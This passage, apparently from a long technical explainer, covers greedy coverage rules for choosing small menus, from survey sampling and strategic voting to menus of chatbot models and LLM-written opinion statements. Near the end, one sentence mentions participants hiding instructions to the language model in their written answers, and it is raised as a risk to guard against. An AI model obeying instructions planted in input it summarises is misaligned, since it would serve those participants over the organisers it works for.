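Splitting the sample at random before choosing a menu reduces the number of people needed. The rule is run on one part, and the menu it chooses is measured on the other. The held-out people played no role in the selection, so only one menu needs an accurate measurement. With $M=1$, the formula gives 738 held-out people. If the menu satisfies about 90% of people, the usual margin of error for a survey percentage suggests that about 140 are enough.

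The chooser shouldn't keep revising the menu until it does well on the held-out group, because that group would then be part of the selection. Greedy menus are nested, so the chooser can instead plan to measure the menu made of the first pick, the menu made of the first two, and so on up to ten. With $M=10$, 1,199 held-out people are enough to measure all ten menus within 5 points. None of these numbers corrects for an unrepresentative sample, such as people who volunteer for an online debate.

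### Representation from a sample

Sampling error can also break the greedy rule's guarantee of justified representation. With exact counts for a population of $n$ people, $k$ greedy picks leave at most $n/(k+1)$ unsatisfied people whom any single option would satisfy. Justified representation requires this number to be below $n/k$. For four picks, these limits are 20% and 25% of the population, so the margin for error is 5 percentage points. For ten picks, they are 9.1% and 10%, so the margin is less than one point.

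Kehne calculates that a greedy rule needs on the order of $k^5\log m$ sampled people to stay within this margin, ignoring smaller factors. The rule samples new people for each pick so that luck in one round doesn't affect the next. A more elaborate method needs about $k^4\log m$ people, and any method needs at least about $k^3$ in the worst case. Doubling the menu length $k$ therefore multiplies the sample by about 32 for the greedy rule and 16 for the more elaborate method.

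The improvement from $k^5$ to $k^4$ may be purely theoretical for ordinary menus, because the newer bound also includes the ninth power of $\log k$. Kehne found that votes from participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money, required fewer people than the worst case.

### When one approval changes the menu

A greedy menu can be fragile even when everyone gives complete answers. In *Robustness of Greedy Approval Rules*, Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek prove that for every menu size there are cases where adding or removing a single approval replaces every option on the greedy menu. Their example for a menu of two options has five people.

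| Person | Approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | P1, Q1 |
| 2 | P1, Q2 |
| 3 | P2, Q1 |
| 4 | P2, Q2 |
| 5 | Nothing |

Every option has two approvals, and the rule breaks ties in favor of the P options. It picks P1, which satisfies persons 1 and 2, and then P2, which satisfies persons 3 and 4. If person 5 now approves Q1, Q1 leads with three approvals, so the rule picks it first and then adds Q2, which satisfies the two remaining people. One extra approval has replaced both options, whereas under top-k it can never replace more than one.

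The two menus share no options, but their coverage is nearly the same. The P options still satisfy four of the five people, and the Q options satisfy all five. A chooser who cares only about coverage could use either, but the designers of P1 and P2 might object to their options being dropped because of one person's extra tick.

Finding the smallest number of changed approvals that would alter a menu is NP-complete. Faliszewski and colleagues therefore measured stability by adding or removing approvals at random and recording how many changes it took, on average, to alter the result.

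Another simple test is to resample the people surveyed. From a survey of 100 people, the chooser draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and runs the rule again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often each option is picked. In the chair example, the rule would pick D instead of C as the third chair in about 16% of the runs. In roughly one run in nine, three chairs would fall short of 90% and the rule would need all four.

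Similar options should be counted together. If one chair appears in half of the resampling runs and an almost identical chair appears in the other half, the menu reliably contains one of them, and the maker can choose whichever is cheaper. The tie-breaking order should stay the same in every run, or changes caused by random tie-breaking will look like sampling error. Resampling reuses the people who shaped the menu, so it can't replace measuring coverage on held-out people.

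Another response is to choose the menu partly at random. *Robust Committee Voting, or The Other Side of Representation* (2025) develops proportional rules under which a small change in approvals only slightly changes the probability of each menu. The chooser then has to justify a partly random choice, which may be harder than justifying a close result.

### When people want the same thing

People who all want the same thing may also answer differently because they have poor information. Han, Ivaniuk and colleagues (2026), in *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting*, model residents who vote on public projects without knowing how well each would turn out. Each resident forms a good or bad impression of every project independently and approves the ones that made a good impression. The better a project is, the more likely it is to make a good impression.

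If all projects cost the same and the population is large enough, the greedy coverage rule almost certainly picks the set with the highest total quality, which is a different goal from satisfying the most people. The rule succeeds because the people still unsatisfied after the first pick have the same tastes as everyone else and only formed a worse impression of that project, so the other projects have the same order of popularity among them as in the whole population.

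Top-k also finds the best set in this model, and it uses the answers more efficiently. If the first two projects impress 70% and 60% of people, the greedy rule bases its third pick on the remaining 12%, while top-k still uses everyone's answers. The result is reassuring for a chooser who is unsure whether people disagree about facts or tastes, but it gives no reason to prefer greedy coverage. The guarantee weakens when projects have unequal costs, and if there is no limit on how much costs can differ, no rule can guarantee more than half of the best total quality.

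### Hiding an approval

The greedy rule stops counting people once it has chosen an option they approve, so they may benefit from hiding their approval of an option that will win anyway. Suppose 80 people are choosing two options. Sixty approve X, and 25 of those also approve Y. The other 20 approve only Z.

| | X | Y | Z | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers, round 1 | 60 | 25 | 20 | X |
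| Honest answers, round 2 | – | 0 | 20 | Z |
| 25 people hide X, round 1 | 35 | 25 | 20 | X |
| 25 people hide X, round 2 | – | 25 | 20 | Y |

The 25 people get both X and Y by hiding their approval of X, and the 20 who wanted Z get nothing. True coverage falls from 100% to 75%. This tactic takes coordination, because the result would not change if only 19 people hid their approval. It can also backfire. If X had only 44 supporters in total and 25 hid their approval, X would be left with 19, and the rule would pick Y and Z.

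A target share shifts the burden of the deception to the chooser. With a 90% target instead of a limit of two options, honest answers still give X and Z. When the 25 people hide X, the rule picks X and Y, which apparently satisfy only 60 of the 80 people, so it adds Z. Nobody loses an option, but the chooser has to provide three instead of two.

In *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (2021, revised from a 2018 conference paper), Peters calls this tactic Hylland free riding and proves that no rule for choosing three or more options can both prevent it and be proportional, even in a very weak sense. The proof assumes that the number of people is a multiple of $k$, that there are more options than places, and that the rule doesn't pick options nobody approves.

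The weak form of proportionality applies when people fall into groups that share no approved options with each other. If $n/k$ or more people approve a single option and nothing else, that option must be on the menu. The theorem also holds for a coverage requirement, under which each group gets at least one option if there are at most $k$ such groups. Greedy coverage meets both requirements, so for three or more picks it must sometimes reward free riding. The two-pick example shows the same tactic, but the theorem does not apply to it.

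Peters found the core of the proof with a computer. Suppose the menu has three places and there are three people. The first approves a and b, the second only c, and the third only d. The menu must contain c and d, plus either a or b, say a. If the second person now approves a as well as c, the menu must stay the same. Otherwise that person could get both a and c by leaving a off their ballot. A chain of such steps contradicts the original choice of a.

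### Who has a reason to lie

If each person uses only one option and any approved option will do, the 25 people gain nothing from having Y as well as X. They have a reason to lie only if they value a second option or like Y much more than X, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't record.

Unsatisfied people have a stronger motive to lie. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues, 2022) proves that lying can't help them if the rule finds the menu with the highest coverage and breaks ties in a fixed order. An unsatisfied person isn't counted in the winning menu's coverage, so their lie can't lower it. They are already counted in the coverage of any menu they truly accept, so a lie can't raise it.

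Delemazure and colleagues show that the greedy version lacks this protection. Suppose 13 people are choosing two options, and ties go to the option with the earlier letter.

| People | Approve |
|---|---|
| 3 | E and F |
| 2 | E |
| 2 | F and G |
| 2 | G |
| 4 | H |

E and F tie with five approvals each, and the rule picks E. G and H then have four unsatisfied supporters each, and the rule picks G, which leaves the H supporters unsatisfied. If one of them falsely claims to approve F too, the rule picks F first. E and G then have two unsatisfied supporters each, while H has three, so the rule picks H second.

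Both tactics require knowing roughly how everyone else will answer. In a product survey of random strangers, people don't know the counts and have little to gain, so careless answers are probably a bigger problem than strategic ones. An open online vote is easier to manipulate, especially if it shows running totals or if an organised group can join. Adaptive questioning adds another risk, because early participants influence which options later ones see.

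Computational difficulty does little to prevent strategic answers. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a voter can benefit from free riding under one rule for a series of votes, but this result describes the hardest cases and concerns a different rule. The 25 people above only have to compare 35, 25 and 20.

If the same people vote repeatedly, they may learn that approving many options reduces their influence and start naming only their favourite. The greedy rule would then be no better than a popularity count. Hiding the totals until voting closes makes such tactics harder, as does inviting a random sample of voters, which hinders organised groups.

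## Choosing a menu of models

Users of AI chatbots disagree about how a chatbot should behave. Some want it to do what they ask without comment, and others want it to warn them about risks. A developer could train one model for everybody, one for each user, or a small menu of models that behave differently. (A *model* is the trained program that writes a chatbot's answers.)

Developers usually train a single chatbot by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the *reward model*, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

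Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data, the reward model ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, which amounts to the Borda rule. An answer that nearly everyone finds passable can therefore outrank one that half love and half reject.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments also simplify the data before this step by replacing people's judgments on each pair of answers with the majority's choice. This removes the record of which judgments came from the same person, and a coverage rule needs that record.

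A separate model for each user would avoid the averaging, but the developer would have to train, test and store all of them, and each user would have to supply enough data to train one. A menu of a few models is a compromise, similar to Lu and Boutilier's limited choice model but with chatbots in place of products.

### What people want and what 23 models offer

*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compares what people want from models with what existing models provide. It is a preprint by Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues at the company Kera Health Platforms.

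The study recruited 1,789 US adults through Prolific, an online survey platform, and kept 1,649 after excluding those who failed attention checks, took unusually little or much time, or gave no consistent answers. Each participant read ten scenarios that each set two of five values against each other: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one, a user with little savings asks for a resignation letter after a bad day at work. The "autonomy" answer provides the letter, and the "helpfulness" answer first goes through the financial consequences. Participants saw each scenario twice, and a choice counted only if they made it both times.

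A participant's profile is the share of their consistent choices that went to each value. The researchers profiled models the same way, using 21 wordings of every scenario. They tested 27 models from six developers and kept the 23 that answered consistently enough.

| Value | People who put it first | Their average lead over their second value | Models that put it first | Highest weight in any model |
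|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 0.079 | 9 | 0.394 |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 0.113 | 7 | 0.333 |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0.154 | 0 | 0.161 |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0.078 | 0 | 0.257 |
| Equity | 7.6% | 0.203 | 7 | 0.381 |

About 37% of participants put autonomy or helpfulness first, and no model did. Seven models competed for the 7.6% who put equity first.

The labels depend heavily on how the researchers wrote the scenarios. Someone could reasonably call the financial advice in the resignation scenario cautious rather than helpful, and each value appears in only four scenarios.

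Newer models gave autonomy less weight than older ones in five of the six model families. The drop was mostly in low-stakes scenarios such as the resignation letter, where the share of choices for autonomy fell by 22 percentage points on average. A test that shuffled the order of versions within each family suggested that the decline was unlikely to be due to chance ($p=0.013$), but it can't identify the cause. The newest models in the study include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer versions have since replaced.

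The models on this menu come from competing firms, so no one designed it. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when competition alone would serve users with different interests. In its theory, self-interested providers decide how their systems converse, and each user then picks the most useful one. Suppose each user's interests are close to some positive mix of what the providers want for that user. If providers can tailor their systems to individuals, every user does nearly as well as they would with a system built for them using the information all providers share. If each provider has to offer everyone the same model, users may learn nothing useful from any of the models, because a provider may withhold information from everybody if it dislikes what some users would do with it.

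### How the study measures regret

*Regret* is how much worse off a person is with the best option on the menu than with their ideal option. Mitic and colleagues measure a person's benefit from a model by multiplying the person's weight on each value by the model's weight on it and adding up the results. With $\pi_k$ for the person's weight on value $k$ and $\alpha_k$ for the model's, regret under menu $A$ is

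$$M=\max_k \pi_k-\max_{\alpha\in A}\sum_k \pi_k\alpha_k.$$

The first term is the benefit from an idealised model that puts all its weight on the person's first value. No other model can score higher, because weight on any other value gives the same benefit or less.

Suppose a participant made ten consistent choices, four for autonomy, three for honesty, two for helpfulness and one for safety. The best of the 23 models for this person is Grok 4, with weights of 0.158, 0.333, 0.257 and 0.216 on those values. The benefit is

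$$0.4\times0.158+0.3\times0.333+0.2\times0.257+0.1\times0.216\approx0.24.$$

An autonomy-only model would give 0.40, so this person's regret is 0.16.

The measure also implies a minimum regret for people whose first value gets little weight in every model. If no model gives that value a weight above $\beta$, regret is lowest when the remaining $1-\beta$ goes to the person's second value, so it is at least $(1-\beta)m$, where $m$ is the lead of the first value over the second. For people who put autonomy first, average regret is therefore at least $(1-0.161)\times0.154=0.129$. Their actual average was 0.201, the highest of any group.

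### Two models against 23

The average regret with all 23 models was 0.140. A menu of two idealised models, one for honesty and one for autonomy, reduced it by 47%, to 0.074. The honesty model alone did about as well as all 23, with an average regret of 0.139.

The two-model menu was much less favourable to people who put equity first. Their average regret was 0.247, compared with 0.175 under the existing models. Mitic and colleagues therefore also looked for menus that minimise *worst-group regret*, the average regret of the group that fares worst when people are grouped by the value they put first. The best pair for this is autonomy and equity, which lowers worst-group regret to 0.152 but raises mean regret to 0.102.

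They describe a trilemma between keeping the menu small, giving each person the model that suits them best, and keeping regret similar across groups. They prove only that if every menu small enough to be practical leaves a large gap between groups, a developer can't close the gap while still matching people to their best models. (Giving the better-off groups worse models would close it, but would help nobody.) In the survey data, the conflict can be substantial. With three idealised models, the lowest possible worst-group regret is 0.093, and achieving it raises mean regret from 0.032 to 0.045.

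A developer is more likely to add models to an existing menu than to start again. The researchers started with the 23 models and added idealised models greedily, at each step choosing the one that reduced regret most.

| Goal at each step | Models added, in order | Fall in mean regret | Fall in worst-group regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest mean regret | Autonomy, honesty, safety | 81% | 17% |
| Lowest worst-group regret | Autonomy, equity, honesty | 74% | 64% |

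Autonomy is chosen first either way. Adding equity next, rather than safety, improves the mean slightly less but helps the worst-off group much more. The usual $1-1/e$ guarantee applies only to the first row, because total benefit is submodular and worst-group regret generally isn't.

### How much depends on the idealised models

The comparison between two models and 23 isn't like for like. Each value appears in four of the ten scenarios, so a model that answered every scenario consistently could have a weight of at most 0.4 on any value. The idealised models each have a weight of 1 on a single value. A developer could build a model that scored that way on the same test only by making it answer inconsistently in every scenario that didn't involve that value.

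For the participant with four choices for autonomy, a model that made exactly the same ten choices would give a benefit of $0.4^2+0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=0.30$, which is 0.10 below the ideal. No fully consistent model could do better for them. Some of the 0.140 average regret is therefore unavoidable for real models, although not for idealised ones.

Mitic and colleagues defend the measure as the expected agreement between a person and a model on a random trade-off. They also tested an alternative in which a person's ideal model shares their profile, and regret is the distance from that profile to the nearest model's. Under this alternative, the participant is 0.28 from Grok 4 and 0.71 from an autonomy-only model, so the preference between them reverses.

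The same thing happened across the whole sample, where the average distance was 0.226 with the 23 models and 0.817 with the honesty and autonomy pair. Three models with more balanced profiles, placed to suit the participants, reached 0.217, slightly better than all 23. Existing models have similar profiles under both measures, but the two single-value models do well only under the first. Both measures suggest adding a model that gives more weight to autonomy.

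The main results also assume that every person gets the model that suits them best. In practice, a chatbot has to infer which one that is. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) studies this problem for a fixed list of chatbot personas, where each user arrives once and reveals their preferences only by choosing between two answers to each question. Mitic and colleagues simulated poorer matching by using only half of each person's answers to choose their model. The two-model menu's advantage over the 23 fell from 47% to 42%. Across 50 random halves of the scenarios, the advantage averaged 31%, with a low of 13%. When people stated only their first value, it was 35%.

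Participants came from one country and one online platform, and people elsewhere may want different things. The five values also leave out others, such as cultural appropriateness.

### A 90% target on the same data

Mitic and colleagues minimised regret and did not set a coverage target. The calculation below uses their published shares but is not theirs. It counts a person as satisfied if at least one model on the menu prioritises that person's top value, and it assumes a developer could build such a model for each value.

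| Pick | Value the model puts first | Added coverage | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| 2 | Honesty | 22.6% | 55.2% |
| 3 | Autonomy | 19.2% | 74.4% |
| 4 | Helpfulness | 18.1% | 92.5% |

A 90% target therefore takes four models and leaves out the 7.6% who put equity first. (The shares add up to 100.1% because of rounding.) If the rule were limited to the 23 existing models, it would pick one each for safety, honesty and equity and stop at 62.8%, because none of the other 20 would satisfy anyone new.

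Because each participant chose only one model, a popularity count would pick the same models as the greedy rule. Asking participants which models they would accept could produce a shorter menu, because their approvals would overlap.

The next table compares coverage with the two kinds of regret. The coverage figures and the last menu's regret come from the published shares and average leads. The other regret figures are from the study.

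| Menu | Selected for | Coverage | Mean regret | Worst-group regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 existing models | – | 62.8% | 0.140 | 0.201 |
| Honesty, autonomy | Mean regret | 41.8% | 0.074 | 0.247 |
| Autonomy, equity | Worst-group regret | 26.8% | 0.102 | 0.152 |
| Safety, honesty, autonomy | Mean regret and coverage | 74.4% | 0.032 | 0.215 |
| Honesty, autonomy, equity | Worst-group regret | 49.4% | 0.045 | 0.093 |
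| Safety, honesty, autonomy, equity | Mean and worst-group regret | 82.0% | 0.014 | 0.078 |
| Safety, honesty, autonomy, helpfulness | Coverage | 92.5% | 0.015 | 0.203 |

The best pair for mean regret covers only 41.8% of people, while the greedy pair, safety and honesty, covers 55.2%. The pairs differ because coverage measures only how many people get a model for their first value, while regret also depends on how strongly they prefer that value. Safety has the largest group, but its members prefer it to their second value by only 0.079 on average, which is less than one choice in ten, so many of them lose little if they get a model for their second value. People who put autonomy first prefer it to their second value by about twice as much.

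If we start with all five idealised models and remove one, everyone who wanted it moves to their second value, so mean regret rises by the group's share times its average lead. Removing safety raises mean regret by $0.326\times0.079=0.026$, and removing autonomy raises it by $0.192\times0.154=0.030$, although the autonomy group is much smaller.

By the same calculation, leaving out helpfulness adds 0.014 to mean regret and leaving out equity adds 0.015, so a developer with four places can drop either one with almost the same effect on mean regret. A developer who wants to maximise coverage would drop equity, because that leaves out 7.6% of people instead of 18.1%, but one who wants to minimise worst-group regret would drop helpfulness, because the people left out would lose 0.078 on average instead of 0.203.

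These data don't firmly support either choice. When the researchers estimated profiles by other methods, at least 93% of participants kept the same first value, but a shift of a few percent could take the four-model menu below 90%. The idea of a first value is also shaky, because only 22.6% of the participants with ten consistent choices had choices that fitted a single ranking of the five values. A better coverage test would count people as satisfied when their own regret is below some threshold, so that a person with nearly equal first and second values could accept a model for either. This test requires each participant's profile, not just the group averages.

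### PALM: a model for every weighting

A developer can also build a menu without surveying users. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) start with programs that score answers for traits such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They represent a person's preference as a set of weights, one per trait, that add up to 1. Their algorithm, PALM, builds a menu that contains a nearly optimal model for every possible set of weights.

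Let $J_w(\pi)$ be the weighted score of model $\pi$ under weights $w$, minus any penalty for straying too far from the original model, and let $\mathrm{opt}_w$ be the highest such score that training can achieve. The menu $P$ must contain, for every $w$, a model with

$$J_w(\pi)\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{opt}_w-\delta.$$

The developer chooses the tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. PALM then works in three stages.

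1. It lays out a grid of weightings, spaced so that every possible weighting is close to one on the grid.
2. It looks for a weighting on the grid that the existing models might not serve well enough, trains a model for it, and repeats until none remain.
3. It removes redundant models with the greedy algorithm for set cover.

The second stage trains fewer models because it can rule out some weightings without training a model for them. Suppose the best model for helpfulness alone scores 10 on helpfulness, and the best model for harmlessness alone scores 6 on harmlessness. Then no model can score more than 8 when the two count equally. If an existing model scores 7.8 with equal weights, it is within 5% of the best possible score, so there is no need to train another for that weighting.

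In the third stage, the weightings on the grid take the place of people, and the models are the options. A model "covers" a weighting if it is good enough under that weighting. The target is to cover 100% of the grid, including weightings that may not match any user's. A developer with survey data could instead count each grid point in proportion to the number of people near it and stop adding models at 90% coverage.

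Kim and colleagues prove a very loose upper limit on the menu's length. With three traits, the limit can be about 11,500 models even when the settings allow a model to score up to 60% below the best (and somewhat lower because of $\delta$). The menus in their experiments were far shorter. For two tasks they retrained a small language model, fully or in part, and for the other two they combined existing models while generating each answer.

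| Task | Traits | Weightings on the grid | Models built | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| General assistance | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer, a set of rated answers | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

The experiments compared PALM's menus with menus of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weightings. PALM's worst shortfall, as a percentage of the best score, was the smallest or close to it in every case. It did worse on absolute shortfall in a few cases where the menu was very short. The comparison slightly favors PALM because the simpler methods, unlike PALM, built only the models they kept.

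Spacing the weights evenly can waste a place on the menu. For example, when asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, a model with equal weights on two traits gave almost the same answer as a model trained for just one of them. PALM instead used weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, and the resulting model gave a distinctly different answer.

Scoring programs did all the judging, so these experiments can't show how many people would accept at least one model. A model that scores within 5% of the best may still be unacceptable if every available model behaves badly.

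Some traits don't need a menu. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, found that human ratings of helpfulness and correctness disagreed about the better answer in fewer than 3% of pairs, and one model could improve both. Helpfulness and brevity disagreed in 77% of pairs, and in the main test no model improved both. On a second dataset, rated by an AI system, the rate of disagreement did not predict which traits a model could improve together, partly because long and repetitive answers distorted the scores.

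They also tried to handle new weightings without further training, either by using the nearest existing model or by blending two neighbouring ones. Both methods helped, but neither reliably matched a model trained for the new weighting, so a short menu still gives worse results to people whose weightings fall between its models.

### Dividing people among a few policies

If a developer knows what each person wants, it can develop the models and group the people they serve at the same time. *Personalized Reinforcement Learning with a Budget of Policies* (2024) studies how to do this when a fixed number of *policies*, the rules by which a trained system chooses its actions, must serve a larger number of people. The algorithm assigns each person to the policy that suits them best, retrains each policy for the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps.

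In one test, 25 people each wanted a different tile on a map, and the researchers allowed between one and 25 policies. Each policy followed a path through a different part of the map. Other tests used simulated walking robots and up to 1,000 people who each wanted a different speed. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) describes a similar procedure for language models, which trains the first few models on the preferences of randomly chosen people, then alternates between assigning people to models and retraining the models.

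Unlike a greedy rule, this method can revise its early choices, and it doesn't need a finished list of options. But it assigns everyone to a policy, even if they find it unacceptable. It also improves average results, so it may move a policy away from the preferences of nine people it already satisfies to make a tenth slightly less unhappy. A developer with a coverage target could use the method to produce candidate models, ask people which they accept, and run the greedy rule.

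A different kind of menu helps officials who have to choose one policy for everybody. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, consider officials who can't agree on how to combine people's interests. Their menu covers a family of formulas, the *p-means*:

$$\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N x_i^p\right)^{1/p},$$

where $x_i$ is person $i$'s benefit. At $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls towards $-\infty$ it becomes the benefit of the worst-off person.

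Suppose one policy gives three people benefits of 1, 4 and 16, and another gives each of them 3. The first has the higher average (7 against 3) and geometric mean (4 against 3), but the second is better for the worst-off person (3 against 1). The algorithm starts with a policy for a very low $p$, finds how far $p$ can rise before that policy may no longer be good enough, trains another policy for that value of $p$, and repeats until $p$ reaches 1. In a healthcare example, three policies were enough to achieve at least 60% of the best possible value for every $p$ up to 1.

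These three policies cover opinions about fairness, not patients. The healthcare organisation still has to pick one, and a patient who does badly under it can't switch to another. A coverage rule would be misleading here for the same reason as it would be for the council's package of policies.

### Proportional alternatives

Another way to handle disagreement is to vary a system's behaviour in proportion to people's preferences. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the example of two answers with almost equal support. Ordinary RLHF without a penalty for departing from the original model always gives the answer that slightly more than half of people prefer, so a small shift in preferences can make the system always give the other answer.

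Kim and colleagues propose that the probability of an answer should be at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who rank it first. The strictest version copies the first choice of a randomly selected person, so an answer that 49% of people rank first appears 49% of the time. Their method approximates this from pairwise comparisons and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

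Proportional answers reflect every group's values some of the time, but a user can't control which answer appears. If a model followed the first value of a random participant in the study by Mitic and colleagues, people who put equity first would get an answer based on equity 7.6% of the time. Averaged over all participants, the chance of getting one's own first value would be the sum of the squared shares, or about 23%. A menu of four models would give 92.5% of people their first value every time, if they could find the right model. Proportional answers make more sense when users can't choose, or when the range of answers is itself useful.

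*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues) uses a set of reward models, each with a weight. The set is *calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of reward models that prefer one answer matches the share of people who prefer it. For example, if 30% of people prefer the first answer, the reward models that prefer it should have 30% of the total weight.

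The researchers prove that the number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error. This is because, if $k$ reward models copy $k$ randomly chosen people, the expected squared error on any pair is at most $1/(4k)$. For example, 25 models keep it to 0.01, which corresponds to an error of about ten percentage points. In experiments, their sets of reward models were better calibrated than the best possible single reward model.

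Good calibration doesn't guarantee coverage. Suppose half of the people rank three answers B, A, C and the other half rank them C, A, B. People then split evenly on every pair. A set of two equally weighted reward models, one ranking the answers A, B, C and the other C, B, A, also splits evenly on every pair, so it is perfectly calibrated. A developer who trained a model on each reward model would have one that gives A and one that gives C, but none that gives B, which half of the people prefer.

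The example also shows that anonymous comparisons can't replace approvals. Both sets of rankings produce the same pairwise percentages, but giving everyone their first choice requires B and C for one population and A and C for the other.

Halpern and colleagues also show that removing reward models that disagree unusually often with the population does not make calibration much worse. This protects users from extreme behaviour, but it may remove the only model that a small group accepts. A coverage rule does not favour mainstream views in this way. It leaves out a group because it has already met the target without them, even if their views are moderate.

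The developer still has to decide how to use the resulting models. It can let users pick one, sample one for each request in proportion to its weight, or query all of them and show several answers to the same prompt.

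## Covering people with a few generated answers

The chair maker had to choose among eight finished designs. When the options are pieces of text, a language model can write new ones during the selection, including some that no participant had thought of.

### Writing a statement for each group

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to condense many people's written opinions into a short slate of statements. The model predicts how highly a person would rate a given statement, and it writes statements that part of a group would rate highly. For $n$ people and $k$ statements, the method has three steps.

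1. Ask for the statement that the best-matched $n/k$ of the remaining people value most. This is the statement whose $(n/k)$-th highest rating is as high as possible.
2. Predict how each remaining person would rate it. Match the $n/k$ people with the highest predicted ratings to the statement, and remove them from the count.
3. Repeat until the slate has $k$ statements.

Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, so each statement serves 20 people, and ratings run from 0 to 6. One statement would get a 6 from 20 people and a 0 from everyone else. Another would get a 5 from all 100. The method picks the first, because its 20th-highest rating is 6 and the second's is 5. A greedy coverage rule that counts a 5 as satisfied would pick the second and stop, because it satisfies everyone.

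Like the *n/k* rule, the method removes only $n/k$ people after each pick, so a view shared by 60 of the 100 people gets three of the five statements. The method is therefore proportional, and it provides balanced justified representation.

The proof resembles the one for greedy coverage. Suppose 20 people would all rate some statement 5 or higher, but the method matched each of them to a statement they rate below 5. When the method removed the first of them, it was still counting all 20, so a statement with at least 20 ratings of 5 or higher was possible. The statement written in that round must therefore have had at least 20 such ratings, so everyone removed with it rated it 5 or higher. That includes the first of the 20, which contradicts the assumption. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, but it assumes that the language model does both jobs perfectly.

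Fish and colleagues chose the balanced requirement over extended justified representation because the extended version can favour bland compromises. Suppose we are choosing two statements for two people. Each person could have a personal statement that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0, or they could share two compromises that each person rates 2. The extended version adds up each person's ratings, so the compromises score 4 per person and the personal statements score 3. The balanced version requires the personal statements because it counts only the statement matched to each person.

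Large populations are a practical problem because the model has to read about everyone whose opinions it is meant to reflect. In the worst case, no method can guarantee representation if each request covers somewhat fewer than $n/k$ people. But the worst case requires a huge supply of statements that each appeal to one arbitrary set of people and nobody else. If opinions have more structure, such as varying along three political scales, each request only needs to cover a random sample of people. The sample size depends on the length of the slate and the complexity of opinions, but not on the size of the population.

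### Two pilots

In the first pilot, Fish and colleagues collected written opinions from 100 US residents on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users, and turned them into a slate of five statements. The main concerns were privacy and data security, user control, and truthfulness. The researchers then surveyed another 100 US residents, of whom 75 said that a statement on the slate captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

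A later version of the paper reports an August 2024 pilot on abortion, again with 100 people to generate the slate and 100 new people to judge it. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted ratings on a seven-point scale with an average error of 0.93 points. It wrote good statements for a given group but was poor at identifying which people could agree, so the researchers formed the groups with a clustering program. In each round, they generated several statements and kept the one with the best predicted ratings.

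For comparison, they gave GPT-4o all the opinions and asked it for five statements in a single request. They then matched 20 of the new participants to each statement on each slate and compared the ratings.

| Lowest rating that counts as satisfied | Step-by-step slate | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" | 54% | 50% |
| "Excellently" | 84% | 78% |
| "Well" | 99% | 97% |

Both slates would meet a 90% target if a rating of "well" counts as coverage, but not if "excellently" is required. The matching assigned exactly 20 people to each statement, so coverage might be higher if people could choose their own. The step-by-step slate did only slightly better, so much of the quality probably came from GPT-4o's ability to write a good summary.

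Generated options can also satisfy people by being vague. In early tests, GPT-4o sometimes wrote only that abortion was a sensitive subject on which people disagree. Nearly everyone could accept such a statement, so a greedy coverage rule with a low threshold might pick it first and stop. Fish and colleagues added a filter for these statements and used a rating scale with more positive levels than negative ones, which encourages people to distinguish a tolerable statement from a good one.

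The method also needs protection from participants who hide instructions to the language model in their answers. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on both the generated slate and each other's statements. The organiser would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed a large group that the slate failed to represent.

### Paying for statements by the word

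Five statements can fill half a page or ten pages. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number of statements with a word budget, which participants share equally. With 80 people and 160 words, each person controls two words, so 20 people together have enough for a 40-word statement.

The method starts with the highest rating level. It tries to generate a statement within a given length that as many of the remaining people as possible would rate that highly, and adds it if it has enough supporters for its length. Only the number of supporters the statement needs then leave the count. For example, if a 20-word statement needs ten supporters and has 30, ten leave and the other 20 remain. When the method finds no more statements with enough supporters at one rating level, it moves down to the next.

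The natural way to run a greedy coverage rule on generated text is to ask for the statement with the most supporters. The supporter counts would be predictions, so the chooser should ask real people whether they approve of the finished statements before reporting coverage.

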